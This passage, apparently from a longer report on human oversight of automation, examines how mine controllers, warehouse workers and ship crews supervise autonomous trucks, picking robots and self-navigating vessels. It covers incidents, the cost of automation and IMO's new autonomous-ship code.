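Haul trucks are much faster, and field workers usually lack time to respond. The screens meant to warn them early can also distract or mislead them. One driver was still zooming out on the display to find a truck's path when its headlights turned towards him. Another misread a truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from it. A third had to look away from the road to use the screen because it was between the front seats.

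People can become less careful around driverless trucks as they get used to them. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than ten metres in front of a turning truck, which braked. The driver didn't stop or report it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. Drivers can usually rely on the trucks to do so, but not on a wet road.

Mines will have fewer field workers as they automate water carts and bulldozers. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list this among the risks of automation, because with fewer people on the ground, anything abnormal is less likely to be noticed. The break-even rule does not account for this risk.

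### What the control room can catch

Controllers have much more authority than field workers, since they can stop one truck or the whole fleet. They can also see where every truck is. But they rely on people in the pit to tell them about wet roads, and this becomes harder as companies move control rooms to distant cities.

The controllers' main problem is workload. A controller interviewed for a doctoral thesis, and quoted in the NIOSH review, said that a manual mine had 40 truck drivers who could think for themselves, but now one controller looked after 25 trucks on average and planned their work, while a colleague called a builder worked on the map. "It's relentless," the controller said. Another researcher, who observed several control rooms, saw controllers go up to six hours, and sometimes an entire 12-hour shift, without a break. They also had to write reports on things the software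 already recorded.

These studies found that controllers were under strain, but none measured how many failures they missed. A 2019 accident at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales illustrates what can happen. A trainee was supervising three semi-automatic bulldozers from a remote station. While the trainee was trying to find a fault in one, another reversed into an occupied excavator. The bulldozer kept pushing toward its programmed position for about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

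The trainee's screen showed camera views of the second bulldozer, but only in a small side panel. According to the NIOSH review, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) also found that no collision avoidance system was working at the time. The trainee had the information and presumably the authority to stop the machine, but was busy with a different failure.

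Some suppliers want each person to supervise many more machines. CiDi says one remote operator can supervise about 100 trucks. If each truck needs two minutes of attention an hour, 25 trucks take up 50 minutes. With 100 trucks, the operator has at most 36 seconds an hour for each, which is too little unless the trucks need far less help. A storm or network failure can also affect the whole fleet at once, leaving the operator little time for each truck.

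Controllers' skills may also become a problem. Many of the first controllers had worked in the mine, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that controllers with little field experience find it harder to work with people in the pit. One underground coal mine avoids this by rotating its miners between the surface control room and the coal face, which maintains their practical knowledge and gives them a rest from the screens. But more automation will leave fewer underground jobs to rotate into, so the arrangement may not last. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants in 1983.

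### Trucks without a cab

Most driverless trucks outside China still have a cab, so a person can get in and drive. In May 2025, the Yimin coal mine in northern China put 100 electric trucks without cabs into service. Each carries 90 tonnes and can work at −40°C, according to Global Mining Review's *World's first fleet of 100 5G-A autonomous electric mining trucks launched*. Tech Edition reports that the mine now needs 24 control-room workers instead of over 1,000 drivers. If both figures refer to the same 100 trucks, the mine would have needed at least ten drivers per truck, compared with about six at Bagdad, so the figures may overstate the reduction in workers.

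Removing the cab can save money as well as protect people. At Yimin, the battery occupies the space where the cab would be. CNMRA reports that another manufacturer's cabless truck can carry up to 20% more and drives equally well in both directions, so it does not need to turn around. EACON (2026) announced in August 2026 that a larger two-way truck, carrying 136 tonnes, was operating at another mine in northern China. Designs like these give driverless trucks advantages that lower driver wages could not easily match.

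A mine that removes the cab from a driverless truck loses a way to recover from a failure, but it loses no oversight if the cab was already empty. If a truck without a cab breaks down, staff can try to move it by remote control. If the radio link has failed too, they have to repair the link, connect to the truck directly or tow it. Meanwhile, a loaded truck blocking a ramp can hold up everything behind it.

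But climbing into the trucks is dangerous too. In December 2019, two driverless trucks at a mine in Western Australia lost communication, and two workers went to drive them manually. The trucks were in exception mode, held still partly by the safety bubbles around the workers' own light vehicles. When the workers switched those vehicles off, the bubbles disappeared and both trucks began to move. One worker was already entering a cab and managed to brake. The other was about to board and stepped out of the way. Every component had worked as designed, but the workers had not checked the lights that showed which mode the trucks were in.

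A cab is also useful only if someone still knows how to drive the truck. In 2018 a worker at another mine manually drove a driverless truck a short distance and parked it, and it rolled forward into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think lost driving skill may have been the cause. During a long network failure, a mine with cabless trucks would have to wait for the network to recover, while a mine whose trucks have cabs could have people drive them if it still employed enough practised drivers.

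## Warehouse workers who pick and pack beside robots

A warehouse robot may have to handle a book and then a soft toy in a plastic bag, whereas a haul truck carries much the same load all day. That variety is a large part of why online retailers still employ so many people. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026 and, according to its latest annual report, over 1.5 million employees (*亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台*, 2026). People do most of the work that needs hands, and the robots do most of the carrying.

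### One order from shelf to truck

Supply Chain Dive toured BFI4, an Amazon warehouse in Kent, Washington, where about 3,500 people work and more than a million items can pass through in a day.

The soap had arrived earlier by truck, and workers unloaded it onto a conveyor belt. At a workstation, someone put it into a gap in a "pod", a tall fabric bookcase full of unrelated goods. Amazon calls this step stowing. A low, flat robot then carried the pod into a fenced storage area.

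When the order comes in, a robot brings the pod back to a picker. A projector lights up the part of the shelves that holds the soap, and the picker moves the soap to a plastic tote. The book goes through the same steps. Because the order has two items, a worker packs them together in a box size that software suggests. If the customer had ordered only the soap, a machine could have measured and wrapped it. Workers then move the packages to the loading dock for the trailers.

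Machines do more of this work at Amazon's newer site in Shreveport, Louisiana. Fortune (2024) describes a storage system there that holds 30 million products and a robotic arm called Sparrow that can handle 200 million different goods. That number measures variety, not speed or mistakes. Karen Weise of The New York Times, who visited the site, said in NPR's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025) that large areas had almost no people in them. Elsewhere in the building, she said, many people were doing work that is "hard to get robots to do efficiently or consistently", a description that covers both cost and capability.

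Similarly, in grocery warehouses built by the British company Ocado, robots drive across the top of a huge grid, lift out crates of groceries and bring them to picking stations, where people or robotic arms fill the orders.

### Why mixed goods are hard to handle

In the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest for research teams, the best robot sorted about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time. A person could sort about 400 an hour in a harder version of the task, with very few errors, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016).

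Robots have improved greatly since then, and the best public evidence comes from Amazon's engineers. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the company's Vulcan robot that puts goods into pods. The robot first has to recognise what it is looking at. This is hard because one warehouse may hold more than a million different products, new ones arrive all the time, and the recorded sizes and weights are only approximate. The elastic bands that stop things falling out of each bin also obstruct the cameras.

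Cameras can't easily show how far a bag of clothes will squash. Camera-only estimates of free space were 36 millimetres too low on average. After the robot pushed against the goods and sensed their resistance, the average error almost disappeared, although individual estimates still varied widely.

Gripping an item with a suction cup can pull a box apart or crease a book's cover. Vulcan's stowing robot instead holds each item between two paddles with small built-in conveyor belts that feed it into the bin. Before that, a second robot hooks the elastic bands out of the way, and a thin metal plank can push other goods aside. A human stower does all this with two hands, often using the new item to make room.

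Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Result | All attempts | Into free space | After pushing goods aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Kept hold of the item and returned it to the queue | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Dropped, damaged or badly placed something | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Each attempt in the middle row wastes a cycle, about 18 to 20 seconds on average. Attempts in the bottom row are more expensive, because someone has to pick up a dropped item or write off a broken one. Robots dropped something in 3.8% of attempts and damaged something in 0.24%.

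### When the obstacle is cost

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to robotic stowing. In March 2025, Vulcan robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. Inbound Logistics' *Enter: A Warehouse Robot with Finesse* describes Vulcan as slightly faster than the average person, which doesn't match that month's figures, though the robot was improving quickly. In a separate test at one workstation, it reached 326 items an hour with software that had learned which attempts were likely to succeed.

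Hudson and colleagues don't give a cost per item, but their figures allow a rough estimate. At Shreveport's starting wage of $19.50 an hour, a person who stows 243 items an hour costs 8 cents an item. The robots also need a person to check the goods and feed them in. One person feeds three robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, so the wage comes to 2.9 cents an item. The robots therefore save about 5 cents an item in wages. A robot that worked 20 hours a day all year would stow 1.6 million items and save roughly $84,000, before the cost of the robot, its repairs and its electricity.

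Mistakes could use up most of that. If each damaged item costs $10 and each dropped item takes a minute of somebody's time, the error rates in the trial would add more than 4 cents to the cost of every item stowed. People also drop and break things, so the robot's extra cost is smaller than this, but that cost explains why Hudson and colleagues warn that more than a very low rate of damage would make the system commercially unviable.

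Picking costs even less in wages per item. At 400 items an hour, the same $19.50 hourly wage comes to about 5 cents a pick, so using a robot can save very little on each item.

Robots also can't handle every item. Amazon says Vulcan can pick and stow about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses and can signal a person to help with the rest. A warehouse therefore has to keep some manual stations and send each item to a station that can handle it. Dividing the shelves between robots and people may be the cheapest arrangement. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, human stowers would work 4.5% faster and would no longer need stepladders.

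By June 2025 Amazon had expanded its trial of Vulcan robots at a warehouse in Spokane, Washington, from six to 30, as Leonida (2025) reports in *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*. Amazon's workers stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand. Replacing these workers would take about 8,600 robots at the speed measured in the trial, even if the robots could handle every item.

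A successful trial doesn't guarantee that a robot will stay in use. In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, which coordinates several arms at one workstation and could handle about 75% of item types. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), the company's announcement, said the system had gone from concept to production in just over a year. An update in February 2026 said that Amazon no longer used it but gave no reason, so the withdrawal could reflect cost, poor performance or a change of plan.

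Seasonal demand is a simpler cost barrier. Amazon planned to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holidays, with temporary workers earning an average of $20 an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season* (2026). Amazon pays temporary workers only for the season, but it would pay a robot's fixed costs all year. A robot needed for only six weeks a year would have almost nine times the fixed cost per item of one used all year.

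High fixed costs are a risk for grocers as well. Kroger, an American supermarket chain, has cancelled plans for further Ocado warehouses and will pay Ocado $350 million, according to headlines collected in Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon Robots Keep Getting Smarter*. But Kroger has also announced a $391 million automated distribution centre in Kentucky.

If stowing robots were free, Amazon would probably use them for most of the goods they can handle, provided they didn't break too many. Cost is therefore a good explanation for why many stowers still have jobs, but not for why a person feeds the robots. That person looks for open boxes, expired goods and liquids that the robots can't accept, and Hudson and colleagues say they left this step to people because people are good at checking quality and solving problems.

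### Amazon's internal plans

In October 2025 The New York Times described internal documents from Amazon's automation team, which had a long-term goal of automating 75% of operations. Picciano's blog post *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* reproduces much of the article. The automation team expected robots to let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans it would otherwise need by 2027. Executives told the board the figure could pass 600,000 by 2033, while the company sold twice as many products.

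The team expected to save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. This covers many steps, so it isn't comparable with the 5 cents estimated above for stowing alone. The team estimated that its plan would save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027 and cost under $10 billion. If those forecasts are right, cost no longer prevents a company as large as Amazon from automating a good deal of its warehouse work.

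The Shreveport warehouse is the model for the plan. With about a thousand robots, it employed a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have without automation, and Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. At an older warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, the documents projected that new robots would let the site process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer workers, out of roughly 4,000. If all 1,200 jobs went, each remaining worker would account for 57% more items. Amazon planned to shrink the workforce there by not replacing people who left.

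Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected one group's view and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holidays and said the final number of jobs at Stone Mountain could change. Udit Madan, who runs its worldwide operations, said the company had often used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as at rural delivery depots.

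Amazon's holiday hiring has gone up since then. Its 2026 plan was 20% larger than the year before, while other retailers were cutting back (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*). This is consistent with the documents, which compared future staffing with what Amazon would need without robots. The company could hire more people and still need hundreds of thousands fewer than it otherwise would. The documents also predicted that Stone Mountain would rely more on temporary staff.

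The trend was already visible when the Times published its article. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon sold 11% more units than a year earlier with 1.7% more employees, according to figures from EcommerceBytes. Units sold per employee rose about 9%. The employee count includes office staff and leaves out contractors and temporary workers, so the 9% is only a rough guide to warehouse productivity.

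A defender of Amazon's approach argued in an interview with Fortune (2025) that a highly robotic warehouse could still have a thousand employees or more, because more robots would mean more orders, and more orders would mean more errors and odd cases for people to handle. That is possible, but it depends on orders growing faster than robots improve. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports that better software cut the share of missed picks by 19%, from about 2.2% to 1.8%, in an experiment covering two million picks. The number of packages would have to grow by 24% to produce as many missed picks as before.

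Mohammed Khan, a manager at Amazon's robotic warehouse in Tracy, California, said in IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) that he could not predict whether robots would eventually replace the jobs there, including his own. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* that, for now, automation has given the staff more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting to do.

### Software that directs the workers

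In these warehouses, software does much of the supervising. ERE Weekly describes workers at LGA9, an Amazon warehouse that opened in 2017, where an algorithm determines what goes into each box and where the box goes next. The workers follow instructions on a screen and have to be quick and accurate.

A report by Gutelius and others, cited in Fortune (2019), warned that such software can monitor and micro-manage people, and could contribute to stagnant wages and higher turnover. Studies of Amazon's own workers raise similar concerns but rely on people who volunteered their views. In February 2021 the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, collected nearly 1,000 responses from Amazon workers in an online survey. Respondents said that robots had sped up the work and forced them into fast, repetitive movements, though unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer a union survey.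 Researchers who analysed workers' posts on Reddit found that robotic warehouses were easier on the body but more mentally draining.

Software has begun to advise the managers too. Project Eluna, which Greenawalt describes, is an AI system that predicts bottlenecks and recommends where to move staff. Amazon planned to try it in a Tennessee warehouse during the 2025 holidays. Managers keep the authority because they can reject its recommendations. But Amazon wants to spare them from watching dozens of dashboards, and managers who stop watching the dashboards will find it harder to tell when Eluna is wrong.

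### Injuries with and without robots

Amazon argues that robots make warehouses safer by taking over heavy lifting and reaching. A study published in *ILR Review* in April 2025, and summarised by IT之家, partly supports this. Serious injuries were 40% less common in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its conventional ones, but minor injuries linked to repetitive movement were 77% more common.

Earlier reports had found higher injury rates in Amazon warehouses with robots. The Strategic Organizing Center compared the injury records that Amazon had submitted to the US government for 2017 to 2020. The investigative news organisation Reveal examined records from 28 Amazon warehouses and gave the one in Tracy as an example. Reveal also found that Amazon's rate of serious injuries was more than double the industry average.

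The findings on robots conflict less than they seem to. If a conventional warehouse had four serious and four minor injuries per 100 workers, the study's percentages would imply 2.4 serious and 7.1 minor injuries in a robotic one. The total would rise from 8 to 9.5, so counting every injury equally would make robots look dangerous even though serious injuries had become rarer.

Amazon objected to Reveal's comparison with the rest of the industry, saying that it records injuries, even minor ones, more aggressively than its rivals do. This objection is reasonable, but it is much weaker against a comparison between Amazon's own robotic and non-robotic warehouses, unless the robotic ones also keep stricter records. A better objection to that comparison would be that robotic warehouses may differ in other ways, such as how busy they are, and a simple comparison of injury rates can't separate those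 differences from the effect of the robots.

### Who could stop a failure

Pickers have little oversight of the robots around them. They see the pod in front of them and the instruction on the screen, but not the software that sent them. They can refuse to pack a broken bottle, but that authority covers only the one item. Their skill is in handling goods, and they have to work fast, so stopping to investigate something odd sets them back. Most of them also work outside the robots' fenced area. At RDU1, an Amazon warehouse, red tape marks the robots' routes and green tape shows where people may walk. Fast Company reports that few people other than technicians are welcome on one of Amazon's robot floors.

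The technicians and floor monitors (Amazon calls the monitors "Amnesty Floor Monitors") who go in among the robots come much closer to passing the five-part test. The robots alert them when something is wrong, according to Which?'s *Amazon uncovered*, and the monitors can see a fallen item or a stuck machine for themselves. They are allowed to restart robots and clear the floor. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* describes a worker whose green vest made nearby robots stop as he approached. A stopped robot is usually safe, so they have time to think, unlike pilots near the ground. Robots drop things so often that the staff who deal with it get daily practice.

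However, these workers oversee only what happens near them. A floor monitor can deal with a jammed robot but has no particular reason to notice that the software is sending thousands of correctly picked orders to the wrong city. Shreveport employs more than 160 technicians, roughly one for every six robots. If a quarter of them are on shift at once, each looks after about 25 robots.

Some robot suppliers also use remote staff, who look through a robot's camera when it signals for help and show it where to grip. If a robot handled 600 items an hour and flagged 1% of them, and each took 20 seconds to resolve, it would need two minutes of help an hour. One person could then serve up to 30 such robots if the requests never overlapped. The remote worker has the authority to correct the grip on each flagged item, but sees only those items and so misses any that the robots handle wrongly without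 flagging.

A person who only resolves the exceptions a robot reports would have missed many of Vulcan's errors. When the robot detected that an item wouldn't fit, it usually kept hold of the item and put it back in the queue. Many of the items it dropped came from attempts where it failed to detect this kind of problem and carried on, so it had nothing to report. In other cases it did detect a problem, but the engineers had chosen to let it take the risk and had not programmed it to ask for help. For example, it went ahead when it detected that an elastic band was still in the way, because 60% of those attempts succeeded.

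### Catching wrong or damaged goods

The best argument for seeing pickers and packers as overseers is that they handle the goods after the robots do. A picker who finds a crushed box, or a bin whose contents don't match the screen, has found an error that the robot or the inventory software may have missed. Amazon credits its combination of automation and human judgment for an undamaged package rate of 99.9%. That figure doesn't show how much people contribute, but their checks could matter a lot. If robots stowed everything and damaged something in 0.24% of attempts, as in the trial, Amazon could maintain 99.9% only if people or machines caught most of the damage before it reached customers.

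This is quality control, and it costs almost nothing extra while a person is picking the goods anyway. It becomes oversight of the system only if someone puts the reports together. A picker who finds one torn book sees an accident, but someone who reads fifty such reports might discover that a robot is folding the pages back as it pushes books into bins, which was one of Vulcan's faults. The overseer is the person who reads all fifty reports and can take the robot out of service.

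Other failures don't show up in the goods that pickers handle. In 2019 an electrical fault in a robot started a fire that destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in the south of England. Raconteur reported that the company put the cost at more than £100 million. A picker checking groceries for bruises and broken eggs would have had no reason to expect the fault.

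## Crews on cargo ships

A cargo ship's crew of about 20 people steers the ship, repairs its engines, ties it up in port and looks after the cargo. If a fire breaks out in mid-ocean, the crew has to put it out, because nobody else can get there in time. Engineers have automated parts of this work since the 1960s, and a few ships can now cross a fjord and dock by themselves, but almost every cargo ship still carries a crew.

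### What the crew does

Deck officers take turns running the bridge, often for four hours at a time. The officer of the watch tracks the ship's position, watches for other vessels and changes course to avoid them. An autopilot does most of the steering in open water. At night a rating, a seafarer who is not an officer, normally keeps lookout on the bridge.

Engineers look after the main engine, generators, pumps and fuel system. They spend much of their time on maintenance, such as cleaning filters and replacing worn parts. Deck ratings remove rust, paint the ship, check that the cargo is secure, and handle the heavy mooring ropes in port.

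Safety treaties are written for ships whose crews do most of this work. *Autonomous shipping*, a summary by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, lists watchkeeping, firefighting, securing cargo and maintenance among the areas where existing rules may not fit ships without crews.

Most people on board do several of these jobs. A rating who keeps a lookout at night may paint the deck in the afternoon and carry a fire hose in an emergency, so automating one job rarely lets a ship sail with a smaller crew.

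### Fewer people in the engine room

A large cargo ship of the 1950s could have a crew of 40 or more. Engineers stood watch in the engine room day and night, reading gauges and adjusting valves by hand. From the 1960s, shipbuilders added sensors, automatic controls and a way to run the main engine from the bridge. Engineers could then work during the day and leave the engine room empty at night, with an alarm to wake one of them if something went wrong. Diesel engines also needed fewer people than steam. Crews of 20 to 25 became normal on large ships.

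Airlines automated the flight engineer's monitoring in a similar way and then eliminated the job. Ships kept their engineers because the engineers also do repairs. An airliner with a faulty pump can land within hours, but a ship may be a week from the nearest port.

### Ships that can sail themselves

The best-known autonomous cargo ship is the Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship owned by the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara. It carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory at Herøya to the port of Brevik, which takes about an hour. In March 2023 it made its first fully autonomous voyage under human supervision. About two years after the ship's christening, Yara reported that the ship can leave the quay, make the crossing and dock while an officer watches.

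At that time the ship still had a crew of three, who moored it by hand while engineers tested robotic mooring arms. Tests had not yet begun on the AI system meant to respond to other ships, obstacles and weather, so an officer still had to look out for traffic.

Progress has been much slower than companies expected. Ship Technology reports that in 2018 Kongsberg, which supplies the Yara Birkeland's technology, and other companies were aiming for remote operation by 2019 and full autonomy by 2020. BIMCO (2022), a shipowners' association, expected the ship's crew to move ashore in 2023. Yara's project staff blamed the delay on the technology, which took longer than expected to make reliable, and on the lack of regulations for approving it.

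By June 2026 one job, the chief engineer's, had moved ashore. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a chief engineer who oversees three ships from a control centre. Kongsberg Maritime had earlier named the project's three ships as the Yara Birkeland and two electric barges, Marit and Therese, which carry goods across the Oslofjord for the grocery company ASKO. The chief engineer can control the ships' power systems, ballast water and deck machinery from a desk. Marit still carries two people, who can take control if necessary. The project team next wants approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

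Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, funded by the Nippon Foundation, has tested larger ships on longer routes. In early 2022 the container ship Suzaku sailed autonomously for most of a 790-kilometre round trip from Tokyo Bay, with a crew on board. Another container ship, the Mikage, used drones to carry mooring lines to the quay. The programme's second stage involved four ships and two control centres, according to IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session* from May 2026. It was meant to prepare the technology, rules and working methods for commercial use.

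Some smaller vessels already work with nobody on board. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that the Norwegian company Reach Subsea has one in the North Sea and another in Australian waters. These vessels survey the seabed and carry no freight. According to SINTEF, replacing a large offshore ship with the 24-metre Reach Remote 1 cuts emissions by 90% and crew needs by 75%.

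A survey vessel can be much smaller if nobody has to live on it. A cargo ship can't save as much this way because it still needs room for its cargo. SINTEF researcher Håvard Nordahl therefore wants ships to be independent enough for one crew to oversee several.

### What a crew costs

The crew of a large container ship cost $3,299 a day, or about $1.2 million a year, according to figures from the accountants Moore Stephens that Bloomberg published in 2014. This was 44% of the ship's operating expenses, which in shipping exclude fuel and the cost of the ship itself. If those brought the total to $40,000 a day, the crew would account for about 8%.

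MUNIN, an EU-funded research project that ended in 2015, made an influential early estimate of how much an uncrewed ship could save its owner. The project designed a bulk carrier that would cross the open sea without a crew, with people coming aboard to take it in and out of port. One person ashore would monitor six ships. MUNIN estimated that the ship would be worth $7 million more to its owner over 25 years than a conventional one, after discounting future savings. That equals about $660,000 a year at an interest rate of 8%.

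Savings on wages were only part of this gain. A ship without living quarters is lighter, meets less wind resistance and doesn't have to heat or light cabins, so it burns less fuel. But it may need a more expensive fuel, because engineers have to heat and clean heavy fuel oil on board. Nobody had built the ship, so the estimate depended on assumptions about all of these costs.

More recent evidence comes from the Yara Birkeland, though it is only one unusual ship. Jon Sletten, an adviser on the project, said that Yara saved money on every container the ship carried but would take a very long time to recover its investment. The ship carried 21,826 containers in about two years and sailed two and a half times a week on average, which is too little to spread the fixed cost of developing a new kind of ship thinly. Sletten thought the publicity made up for the long payback, but later owners of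 autonomous ships can't expect the same attention. The trade site gCaptain says the commercial value of autonomous ships is still unresolved.

An invented example shows why automating the bridge watch alone saves so little. Suppose a ship has a crew of 20 that costs $1.2 million a year. Automating the watch lets the owner remove three deck officers and save $300,000, but sensors and a data link cost $150,000 a year. That leaves $150,000 per ship to pay for having someone ashore on duty day and night, which takes about five employees and costs $600,000 a year. The owner therefore breaks even only if each operator on duty supervises at least four ships.

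The other 17 people still need cabins, food, lifeboats and flights home. If the owner could remove them too, the saving would be $1.2 million. If backup machinery and extra repairs in port added $400,000 a year to the cost of the data link and sensors, the owner would still have $650,000 left, enough to pay an operator to watch only that ship.

Most of the saving therefore comes from removing the last crew members, who include the people hardest to replace. No machine can yet do the range of repairs that a ship's engineers do at sea. An owner can install a second engine so that repairs can wait until the ship reaches port, but that engine costs money and needs maintenance too.

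Ships on short routes have less need for an engineer on board. Kongsberg says the control centre at Horten sends engineers out to fix faults on the ships it monitors. This works for a ship that is never more than about an hour from port, and it helps that electric motors need less maintenance than large diesel engines. On ocean voyages, engineers keep their jobs more because machines can't do the repairs than because automation costs too much. The ship would need someone to make repairs even if all the automatic equipment were free.

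Cost better explains why the officer of the watch still has a job, at least in the open ocean. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a study of a giant ore carrier owned by the Korean company Polaris Shipping. Its bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as an ocean passage. This is similar to leaving the engine room empty at night, and the people who can take over would still be on board. The savings would be small unless the ship could sail with fewer officers, but the officers might get more rest.

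### How well the officer of the watch can oversee the ship

An alert officer of the watch meets all five conditions for oversight. The officer can see other ships through the windows and on radar. If two ships are 12 nautical miles apart and approaching head-on at 15 knots each, the officer has 24 minutes to act, while a pilot near the ground has seconds. The officer can change course or slow down without asking the captain, and practises these skills on every voyage. The officer could also drown if the ship sinks.

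Crews' main weakness is that they struggle to stay alert, especially at night. In 2004, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed a decade of accidents and found that a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night.

One of its later investigations concerned the Antari, a small cargo ship sailing from Scotland to Belgium in June 2008. The officer took over at midnight and soon fell asleep. There was no lookout. The autopilot was working properly and held the ship's course for about three hours, so nothing woke the officer before the ship ran onto a beach in Northern Ireland. The officer and the captain had been alternating six-hour watches, which left neither of them enough time for unbroken sleep.

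Ships now have an alarm designed to prevent this, the bridge navigational watch alarm system. The officer has to reset it every three to 12 minutes, for example by pressing a button. If the officer doesn't, a light flashes on the bridge. After 15 seconds an alarm sounds there, and after another 15 seconds it sounds in the cabin of the captain or another officer. If nobody responds, the alarm alerts more of the crew, usually 90 seconds later. IMO made the system compulsory in stages from 2011.

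A ship travelling at 12 knots would cover only about 2.5 nautical miles before the alarm sounded, even at the alarm's longest setting. But the alarm works only if someone switches it on. The Antari's watch alarm was off. So were the alarms on the Danio, which ran aground in the Farne Islands in 2013 while the officer was asleep, and the Lysblink Seaways, which hit the Scottish coast in 2015 after its officer had been drinking. MAIB found that all three officers had been alone on the bridge. Captains of small ships may be tempted to leave the alarm off because false alarms wake them.

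The alarm also doesn't detect whether an awake officer has noticed a fault. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, and the cable to its satellite navigation antenna soon came loose. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind and currents, and the autopilot followed the estimate. More than 30 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the officers had regularly checked the ship's position but had relied on the faulty source. Comparing it with a second navigation system on the bridge would have revealed the error.

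### One operator for several ships

Massterly, which runs the Norwegian control centre, is gradually increasing the number of ships each operator supervises. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the company received approval for one ship per operator in July 2025 and for two that October. In February 2026 it tried three. The ships still had their bridge teams on board, so the trial could not show whether an operator could deal with an emergency without them.

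In the system that SINTEF describes, the operator normally sees only the most important information about each ship. When a ship gets into difficulty, the software alerts the operator and the screens switch to a full view of it. This lets the operator watch several ships, but the operator depends on the software to detect the difficulty. If a ship is steering by a wrong position, as the Royal Majesty was, the software may not raise an alert. The remote staff who help warehouse robots have the same problem with errors that the robots don't report.

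An operator may also have to deal with two ships at once. Suppose each ship needs someone's full attention 2% of the time, at random. With three ships, two or more would need it at the same time for about 10 hours a year. With six, the number in the MUNIN design, the figure would be about 50 hours, nearly five times as much. As in a mine, the real figure could be higher, because a storm or a network failure could affect several ships at once.

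SINTEF proposes handing the extra ships over to another remote crew. That crew needs time to understand the situation, and someone has to pay to keep it available. In the invented example above, a second operator for every four ships would turn the break-even into a loss of $600,000 a year. One reserve crew shared among many operators would cost each of them less but could be overwhelmed in a storm.

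Ships give an operator more time than mine trucks do, and a shore job may make it easier to stay alert. The operator can go home after a shift, which SINTEF hopes will attract people who want a family life and wheelchair users who could not work on a ship. But the operator can't smell smoke or feel an unusual vibration, and loses all control if the data link fails. The operator is also in no danger if the ship sinks, which removes one of the strongest motives for staying awake.

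### What the law requires

The country where a ship is registered issues it a safe manning document, which sets the smallest crew it may sail with. That crew must be able to handle emergencies as well as routine work. The international collision regulations also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" at all times. The officer of the watch may be the only lookout in daylight if conditions are safe, but not in the dark. The officers of the Antari and the Danio were breaking this rule.

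In May 2026 IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions and is meant to make them as safe as conventional ships are expected to be. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) confirms that the code took effect on 1 July and is non-mandatory, so countries can choose whether to apply it. The collision regulations and other existing treaties still apply to autonomous ships.

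Under the code, every ship must have a human master, or captain, who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. Only one person can be master at a time, but the role can pass to someone else during a voyage. The master may work ashore unless there are "crew or persons on board", in which case the master should be aboard too.

Because of this exception, an owner who keeps two engineers on a ship to make repairs must also keep a captain aboard, even if the ship navigates itself. Read literally, the rule would require a captain even when a single technician travels with the ship to fix a pump. An owner can move the captain ashore only after everyone else has left, which is another reason removing part of a crew saves so little.

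The code also addresses most of the conditions for oversight. Remote operators must be at least as qualified as seafarers doing the same work. They must have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand a situation and take control, and the override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. A ship that can no longer operate within its limits, for example because it has lost its data link, must enter a safe state planned in advance. These rules could protect a master ashore from being blamed for a failure nobody could have stopped, but only if inspectors test them under realistic conditions.

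The code sets no limit on how many ships one operator may watch. Each ship needs its own manning document for the control centre, and a centre approved for one ship may need a new review before it adds a second. National authorities therefore have to decide what number is safe, with very little experience to guide them. They may also count remote work as time at sea when operators renew their certificates, so an operator could keep a seafarer's qualification for years without going to sea.

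According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), countries are to gather experience with the voluntary code, adopt a mandatory one by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

### What shipowners and seafarers want

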